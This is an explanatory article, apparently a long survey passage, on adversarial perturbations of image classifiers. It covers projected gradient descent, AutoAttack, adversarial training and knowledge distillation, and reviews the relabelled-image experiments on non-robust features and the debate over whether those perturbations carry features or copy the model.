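# Non-robust features in image classifiers and their use in training smaller networks

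## Image classifiers, small perturbations and distillation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "cat" or "lorry", from a fixed list. Nearly all good ones today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights) are set by training on labelled pictures. For almost any picture that such a network classifies correctly, someone who knows the weights can compute a change that is too faint for people to notice but makes the network misclassify it. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

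Non-robust features seem to be part of the reason small perturbations can fool image classifiers. These features are patterns that predict the label well on ordinary pictures but that a faint change can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which networks learned to classify from such patterns alone. Engineers often make small networks accurate by distillation, training a small "student" to imitate a larger "teacher". Whether the student is also hard to fool depends on the teacher and on the pictures used for the imitation.

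### From pixels to probabilities

The input is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, and each takes a level from 0 to 255. Programs usually divide by 255, so that the range runs from 0 to 1. At the other end of the network, the last layer produces one score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

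$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, and one picture produces the logits 5, 2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.95 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.01 for lorry.

Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, the loss is about 0.05 when the picture shows a cat and about 3 when it shows a dog. The gradient of the loss is how much it would rise or fall for a small change in each weight. Training moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels instead,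 changing them so that the loss rises.

### The size limit

Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a maximum size ε for the perturbation and a norm, which is the rule for measuring that size. Under the L∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single number in the picture. A limit of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 8 levels out of 255, about 3% of the range. Under the L2 norm, the size is the straight-line length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a 32-by-32 picture, an L2 limit of 0.5 permits a change of half the range in one value, or of about 2.3 levels in all 3,072 values at once.

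Most results in this field come from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images and 100 test images. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The typical L∞ limit on perturbations is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

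### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference point for later work. For the L∞ norm it runs like this:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
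3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range of legal pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back (the "projection"):

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 against an attack that takes seven steps of 2 levels each, with a limit of 8 levels. Seven steps are enough to reach the limit and then adjust the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of the full size ε.

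PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima within the limit. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs reached different maxima with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

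Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack with a particular perturbation limit ε, and the figure means little unless both are stated. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The choice of ε matters at least as much as the choice of attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that another classifier, JEM-10, had a robust accuracy of 47.97% at ε = 4/255 and 9.92% at ε = 8/255.

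A measured robust accuracy is also an upper estimate, since an attack may fail on a picture for which a successful perturbation exists. Croce and Hein found two common reasons why PGD fails in this way. One is its fixed step size, which, if poorly chosen, can leave the attack stuck well below the highest loss it could reach. The other is the cross-entropy loss, which is sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying the network's logits by 100 doesn't change its decisions, but the logits of the cat picture become 500, 200 and 0. The probability of "cat" then rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in and the network looks robust even though it isn't.

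Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings left for the tester to choose:

- a version of PGD that begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same procedure with a different loss, a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when all the logits are scaled up together;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
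- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers on defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for more than ten networks, and one fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The drop was only 3 points for a network by Mądry and colleagues, so PGD has some value as a test. It is least reliable when a defence makes the gradients uninformative. Moderate gaps are still common. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same training method at 8/255, so a ranking should not mix PGD figures from some papers with AutoAttack figures from others.

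RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack throughout. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024, with that of ordinary networks. The last column below covers only the robust models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost |
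|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, so an attacker with its weights can still get a wrong answer on about a quarter of the test images.

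### Adversarial training

Most of the networks on that leaderboard owe their robustness to some form of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimize the worst-case loss, averaged over all pictures. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the worst-case loss is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause. For each small batch of pictures, the program runs PGD against the current weights to perturb the pictures, then makes an ordinary weight update using the perturbed pictures and their correct labels. It computes new perturbations at every step because the old ones are out of date once the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation under conditions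 that real networks do not quite meet, but the worst-case loss does fall steadily during training.

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) took 41 hours to train a small network adversarially with ten-step PGD, compared with about 5 hours for the same number of epochs on clean images. Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

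### Distillation and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, started from the observation that a trained network's wrong answers carry information. A good classifier gives a picture of a cat a small probability of "dog" and a far smaller one of "lorry", and the ratio between them records something about how cats look. The correct label alone has none of this. But when the teacher is very confident the small probabilities sit so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature $t$ before the softmax:

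$$p_i^{(t)} = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

At $t = 1$ the logits 5, 2 and 0 gave 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At $t = 4$ they give 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The order is the same, but the student now has a real target to match for "dog" and "lorry" too. These softened probabilities are the soft labels. The usual distillation loss mixes them with the correct label $y$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p_S, y) \;+\; \alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_T^{(t)} \,\|\, p_S^{(t)}\right)$$

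CE is the cross-entropy loss of the student's probabilities $p_S$ at temperature 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are equal. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

The factor $t^2$ keeps the KL term in balance with the label term as the temperature changes. The gradient of the KL term with respect to one of the student's logits is the difference between the student's and the teacher's softened probabilities, divided by $t$. At high temperature the probabilities move closer together, so that difference also shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Without the factor, the gradient would therefore scale as about $1/t^2$, which is roughly a sixteenth at $t = 4$. The same algebra shows that at very high temperatures distillation amounts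 to matching the teacher's logits directly. This isn't always best for a very small student. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4.

Their digit experiments also show how much information soft labels can carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the ordinary labels alone, but 74 when trained on the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the smaller network's training set. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted a single number, its learned bias against answering "3". They tuned that number on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the result. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial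 Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) made an early attempt to use distillation itself as a defence, but stronger attacks defeated it.

### Small networks

Small networks are useful mostly because phones, drones, medical devices and servers without graphics processors have limited memory and power. Three architectures recur in this literature. WideResNet-34-10, a common teacher, has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design. Goldblum and colleagues counted 46.2 million parameters and 13.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per image. ResNet-18, with 18 layers, has 11.2 million parameters and uses 1.1 billion operations. MobileNetV2, designed for phones, has 2.3 million parameters and uses 187 million operations, about 1.4% as many as WideResNet-34-10.

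A network can now be made much smaller with little loss of clean accuracy. Balachandran and Prashant (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, distilled a 23.7-million-parameter ResNet-50 with 78.54% accuracy on CIFAR-100 into a range of small students at temperature 4. One student, 21.6 times smaller than the teacher and with an eighth of the operations, was 2.76 points less accurate. Distillation accounts for only part of the students' accuracy. In the three students for which the paper reports the comparison, it added 0.46, 1.09 and 2.22 points over training on labels alone, and the authors estimate that a gap of under a point between two single runs may be noise. Training students to match the teacher's internal activations as well did not reliably help, and one such method, FitNets, lowered accuracy in all 15 paired runs. The study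 covers one teacher and one dataset, and did not test robustness.

Robust accuracy falls much more than clean accuracy in a smaller network. Goldblum and colleagues trained a WideResNet and a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between a network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed picture. The MobileNetV2, with a twentieth of the parameters, scored 1.3 points lower on clean accuracy (83.59% against 84.92%) and almost 12 points lower on robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD (44.79% against 56.61%).

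Mądry and colleagues attributed this sort of gap to the more complicated boundary that a robust classifier needs. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training pictures, each a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A robust one also has to keep its boundary clear of a box of permitted changes around every point, which takes a larger network. When they tried digit classifiers of increasing size, PGD training failed on the small ones, which gave the same answer for every picture even though they could learn the task well from clean pictures.

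Size alone can't explain how robust a network is, though. When Goldblum and colleagues used plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, their MobileNetV2 had slightly higher robust accuracy than their WideResNet on CIFAR-10 (46.90% against 45.75%), though lower on CIFAR-100 (22.80% against 28.36%). *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same architecture, a ResNet-18. Ordinary adversarial training gave 51.70% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Starting with a narrower network, widening it in stages to the full ResNet-18 and smoothing the training along the way gave 56.52%. AutoAttack might narrow the difference, but these results suggest that ordinary adversarial training leaves some of a compact network's capacity for robustness unused, and a teacher might help the network use it.

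## The experiment with relabelled images

What a teacher can pass on to a small network depends on what the teacher learned from its training pictures, and an ordinary classifier seems to learn much that people cannot see. The main evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to any human. Those networks then classified ordinary pictures fairly well. The experiment is easiest to understand through an invented example that can be worked out by hand.

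### Ten thousand weak pixels

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Suppose each "picture" has 10,000 independent pixels, and each pixel is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. A single pixel is very weak evidence of the label, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 pixels has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label for 99.9% of pictures.

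An attacker who can shift each pixel by up to 0.06, a small amount compared with the pixel's spread of 1, shifts them all against the label. Each pixel's mean becomes −0.03 times the label, the average lies three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Bad training can't be the reason, because nobody trained this classifier. The attack works because the classifier adds up many weak but real clues, and the attacker can reverse all of them at once.

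Tsipras and colleagues also gave each picture one strong pixel, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this pixel is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. A more accurate classifier has to follow the weak pixels when they indicate a different label from the strong one. The paper proves that this limits robust accuracy to at most $19e$ for a classifier with a clean error rate of $e$, so at 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%.

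The strong pixel is misleading in 5% of pictures, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of all pictures errs on at most a fifth of those. If an attacker reverses the weak pixels in a picture whose strong pixel is right, the result is statistically identical to a clean picture of the other class with a misleading strong pixel. The classifier assigns such pictures to that other class at least four times in five, so it gets the attacked picture right at most one time in five. Pictures whose strong pixel is right make up 95% of the total, so the classifier gets at most 19% of all pictures right this way. In the remaining 5%, the attack leaves every pixel pointing the wrong way. More training data would not raise the 19% bound, because it comes from the task itself.

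The training method does matter, though. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak pixels are slightly stronger (a mean of 0.04), a linear classifier with standard training gets over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same classifier gives 95% for both.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues generalised this into a set of definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that takes a picture $x$ and returns a number, such as a score for how furry the picture is. They rescale every feature so that, over the whole distribution of pictures $\mathcal{D}$, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

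$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

In words, multiply the feature's value by the label and average over all pictures. The result is positive if the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

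The average $\mathbb{E}$ is again over $\mathcal{D}$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations of the picture $x$. For each picture, the attacker picks the perturbation that makes the product smallest, and the average of these products must still be at least $\gamma$. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. Its average under attack is negative, so the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

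In the invented case, the average of the weak pixels, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which shifts of 0.06 reduce to −0.95. The strong pixel has a usefulness of 0.90, which the same shifts reduce only to 0.84. The average is therefore the non-robust feature but also the more useful one, so training that rewards only accuracy will favour it.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and predicts the class from the sum's sign. A deep network fits this description if the features are its penultimate-layer activations, since its logits are weighted sums of those activations. Ordinary training sets the weights only by how useful the features are, while adversarial training also penalises weight on features that an attacker can reverse.

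The definitions are for two classes but extend to more. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses one feature per class and counts it as non-robust if, after a small adversarial perturbation, it correlates with another class instead. The definitions also average over images, so a useful feature can still be wrong about particular ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks there even without an attacker. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, meaningless one can also satisfy the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and relied on their experiments to exclude such mixtures.

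### A training set with only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet whose classes are merged into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. On each dataset they trained one ResNet-50 normally and another adversarially, with an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger images of Restricted ImageNet.

For their first new dataset they wanted pictures in which only the robust network's features predict the label. Nobody knows how to delete features from a photograph directly, so they built new pictures to match that network's activations:

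1. Take a training picture, say of a frog, and keep its label.
2. Pick a second training picture at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second picture by gradient descent until the robust network's penultimate activations are close to those for the frog. On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
4. Store the result with the label "frog".

Step 3 solves

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 ,$$

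where $x$ is the frog picture, $x_r$ the new picture and $g$ the function from a picture to the activations. The random starting picture is there for a reason. Anything the robust network does not respond to should stay roughly as it was in that picture, which has no connection with frogs, so over the whole set those leftovers should not predict the label. This assumes that the adjustment leaves the other features alone, which the researchers could not check directly.

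As a control, they repeated the procedure with the ordinary network's activations. They then trained new networks on both sets of images in the ordinary way and tested them on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
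| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust set kept about 48% accuracy at the smaller limit, although its training involved no attacks. Accuracy levelled off at 48.27% even when Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps or used a different loss, so a weak test doesn't explain the result. The network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, especially at the larger limit. Part of the shortfall is a failure to generalise, since at the limit of 0.25 robust accuracy fell from 77.33% on the training pictures to 62.49% on test pictures converted in the same way. The further drop to 48.27% on ordinary test pictures comes from the difference between converted and real pictures.

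The control separates the effect of the conversion from the effect of the network used for it. The control images mostly resemble the random images they started from, so many look mislabelled. Training on them gave good accuracy on unmodified images but almost no robustness, so the conversion alone does not make a network robust.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this is a kind of distillation. The new network receives only pictures and labels, not the old network's outputs, but it still acquires some of the old network's robustness. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture, which they took as evidence that the pictures were not simply encoding the old network's weights. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to comments on the paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that no standard ingredient of training, such as the optimiser or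 the residual architecture, can be enough to make a network vulnerable on every dataset, because the same ingredients produced a partly robust network here.

### Dogs labelled as cats

If non-robust features really do predict the label, a network should be able to learn from them alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which those features point to one class while everything a person can see points to another. Ilyas and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a dog:

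1. Take a training picture of a dog.
2. Choose a different class as the target, say "cat".
3. Use PGD on an ordinary network to raise the probability of "cat", keeping the perturbation within the limit (on CIFAR-10, an L2 size of 0.5, with 100 steps).
4. Store the perturbed picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".

After altering and relabelling the whole training set, the researchers trained a new network on it from scratch, a method known as perturbation learning. They then tested the network on unmodified images with their true labels.

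Two plausible explanations of adversarial examples predict different results. The first is that the perturbation only exploits the first network's sensitivity to a pattern that is absent from real photographs of cats. The new network could then learn to associate that pattern with "cat", but this would not help it recognise real cats. The second is that the perturbation adds a faint pattern found in real photographs of cats, in which case the new network should recognise some real cats.

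The researchers made two versions of the dataset. In the random-target set, each picture's target is drawn at random from all the classes. In the fixed-target set, each picture's target is the class after its own in the list, so with the usual CIFAR-10 numbering all cats are relabelled "deer", all deer "dog" and all dogs "frog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
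| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the groups are uneven. Dogs account for 118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes, so always answering "dog" would score 58% if the test pictures are spread evenly over those classes. Training on either relabelled set should not lead a network to favour that answer, however, because all labels are about equally common in the random-target set, and the most common label in the fixed-target set is the one that follows "dog".

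The fixed-target set is the harder test, even though its labels follow a simpler rule. With random targets, the visible features are initially unrelated to the assigned labels, but the attack can create a slight correlation. Engstrom and colleagues illustrated this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. Under random relabelling, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". A new network could learn this small difference and classify real cats correctly without using any non-robust feature. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the accuracy might come from this effect.

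With fixed targets, the same feature is associated with the wrong label. Every cat is labelled "dog" and has a feature value of at least 0.9, and every dog is labelled "cat" and has a value of at most −0.9. The feature predicts the assigned label perfectly during training, but a network that relied on it would classify every real cat as a dog. Accuracy well above chance on the true labels must therefore come from features that the attack did reverse.

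Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much their networks had learned from the visible objects, which were paired with the wrong labels in training. They tested the network trained on the CIFAR-10 fixed-target set against both the true test labels and labels shifted by one class, as in training. It matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects. They then computed the perturbations on a robust network, whose answers such small changes seldom alter. A new network trained with these perturbations matched the true labels only 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, so it had mostly learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels, as one would expect from the training labels alone. With random targets, accuracy on the true labels was 25.2% when the perturbations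 came from a robust network, compared with 63.3% when they came from an ordinary one.

On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, the fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target network 55%. These results help check whether years of tuning on the same CIFAR-10 test pictures had inflated the original scores.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

A perturbation computed on one network often fools another that the attacker has never had access to. This is called attack transfer, and the invented case suggests a reason for it. Two classifiers trained on separate samples of that task will both rely on the weak pixels, so the same shift fools both. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that real networks also learn similar non-robust features because those features are in the data.

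To test this, they trained five architectures on a fixed-target set whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples computed on that ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that scored higher on the original test set after fixed-target training were also fooled more often. The pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen class. This is only a correlation across a small number of architectures, but shared features would produce it. Engstrom and colleagues noted that another dataset fits the same trend. Nakkiran (2019) made that dataset, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, from perturbations that don't transfer, and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

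More recent results complicate this account. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD attacks transferred only weakly between ordinary classifiers, and more strongly between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that perturbations transfer better when they are computed on adversarially trained networks. It attributes this to features of recognisable objects, which many networks share, but its evidence is maps of which parts of a picture influence the answer, and such maps are suggestive at best. If the explanation is right, similar non-robust features are only one reason that attacks transfer, and a robust network can still be vulnerable to attacks computed on other robust networks.

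### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which they could calculate the vulnerability exactly. Two classes of points follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how much the points vary in each direction. The best classifier measures distance relative to that variation, so a step of 0.1 counts as a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction with variance 1, but as a whole one in a direction with variance 0.01. The attacker's limit uses ordinary straight-line distance. The vulnerability comes from this mismatch, because a step that is short by the attacker's metric can be long by the classifier's. In a version that replaces the fixed limit with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, weighted by $C$, a direction with variance $v$ adds $\left(\frac{Cv}{Cv-1}\right)^2-1$ to the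 loss, which grows rapidly as $v$ falls towards $1/C$. For a given total variance, the added loss is smallest when all directions vary equally, which makes the two metrics agree up to scale. Robust training produces the same means but blends the covariance with the identity matrix, as if the low-variance directions were noisier than they are. The classifier then relies on them less, even though they help with clean data.

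### What the researchers claimed

In the published version, Ilyas and colleagues centrally claim that classifiers are vulnerable because they respond to features of the data that generalise well to new pictures. On its own, this could mean that every adversarial example works by reversing a useful feature, which the experiments could not establish, but they acknowledge in a footnote that vulnerability may also arise in other ways. Their argument requires only that useful non-robust features exist and that ordinary training makes networks rely on them. If so, fixing other faults, such as overfitting, would not remove the vulnerability.

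Engstrom and colleagues later clarified that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. They agreed that overfitting and high dimensionality can also produce adversarial examples, and welcomed Nakkiran's perturbations as an example. The choice of network also matters, because a dataset may contain a useful non-robust feature that only some architectures can learn. Eric Wallace had suggested that the new networks were in effect distilled from the old one. They considered this the same hypothesis in different words, because copying the old network's features would help on real pictures only if those features were useful there.

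Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that robustness always reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off between the two, but their proof depends on the strongly predictive pixel sometimes indicating the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In that example, ordinary training still produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training produces the better boundary.

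*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* treats the distinction between features and bugs as something to measure. It proposes that adversarial examples that draw strongly on features of the data should have two properties. First, a network trained on them with their target labels should do better than chance on the original test set, as in the relabelling experiment, but not perfectly, since the perturbations may use only a few of the available features. Second, predictions on them should be about as stable as predictions on natural pictures under the kinds of random changes used in training, such as small shifts and flips, because training with those changes encourages features that stay the same under them.

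## Do the perturbations carry features or copy the model?

The networks in the relabelling experiment learned something that works on real photographs, and there are two accounts of where it came from. The perturbations may contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class, or they may contain information about the network that produced them, in which case the new network became accurate by imitating the old one. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. The dispute was about what the result means, since the experiment replicated. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reimplemented the experiment and got it to work, and that no replication attempt failed.

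### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unperturbed pictures with wrong labels. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training set), to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then ran it on all 50,000 training pictures, replaced each label with the network's prediction, and removed every picture it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 pictures, all with wrong labels. He trained a new ResNet-18 from random weights on these pictures alone, and it classified 49.7% of the ordinary test pictures correctly.

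Wallace argued that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, so training on them is an indirect form of distillation. He considered the relabelling experiment a special case of this, in which the perturbations are not essential. The pictures don't have to come from the same task. He took a network with 99.1% accuracy on handwritten digits and had it classify pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels classified 91.0% of real digits correctly, or 94.5% when Wallace first matched the mean and variance of the clothing pictures to those of the digits.

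He also scattered 32 points at random in a square of side 1, randomly assigned each point one of two labels, and trained a small network until it had memorised them all. He then shifted the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to change the network's answers, and trained a second network on the shifted points with those wrong answers as labels. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well only about one time in a hundred. The original labels had no relation to position, so the second network must have picked up part of the first one's decision boundary.

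Engstrom and colleagues replied that "distillation" could mean two things. The student could recover its teacher's weights, but the relabelling experiment also works between different architectures, where this is impossible. Or the student could learn to use the same features as its teacher, which was their own hypothesis. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network might label a horse "frog" because of a green background. A new network trained on that label would then associate green with frogs, which helps on real pictures because the association is partly true.

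*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that a student can learn to recognise digits from pure noise by matching teacher outputs that have nothing to do with digits. Knowledge can pass through the weights in this case because the student starts from the same initial weights as its teacher. Ilyas and colleagues' networks of other architectures did not share initial weights with the original network.

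Engstrom and colleagues also doubted that a network's predictions on arbitrary inputs are enough to reproduce it. A few labelled points can determine a linear classifier, but a deep network is flexible enough to fit the same predictions in many ways. They cited a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Later results make this argument look weaker. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) used pictures from unrelated sources to distill ResNet-50 teachers, with accuracies of 95.48% on CIFAR-10 and 77.45% on CIFAR-100, into ResNet-18 students.

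| Pictures used for distillation | CIFAR-10 student | CIFAR-100 student |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's training pictures | 95.98% | 78.35% |
| Computer-drawn abstract patterns | 94.02% | 73.27% |
| Photographs of food | 93.24% | 71.45% |
| Random noise | 69.24% | 22.09% |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.39% | 23.01% |

Even when trained on noise, the CIFAR-10 student scored far above the 10% expected from guessing. These students had an easier task than Wallace's, though, because they received soft labels instead of a single class. Variety seems to matter more than realism. The CIFAR-10 student learned almost nothing from the aircraft photographs, although they are real, presumably because its teacher put nearly all of them in one class.

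Wallace's result shows that success after training on wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of non-robust features. His pictures were unaltered, so the new network may have learned from visible cues such as the green background. In the fixed-target set, by contrast, every picture takes the label of the next class in the list. The true class alone determines the label, so the label contains no information about the first network. Whatever the new network learned about the true classes must have come through the perturbation.

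The control in which Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network does little to help choose between the two accounts. The robust network would not have given most of the labels assigned in that control, so a student had little to copy. Both accounts therefore predict that the student would learn almost nothing about the true classes.

### Perturbations that affect only one network

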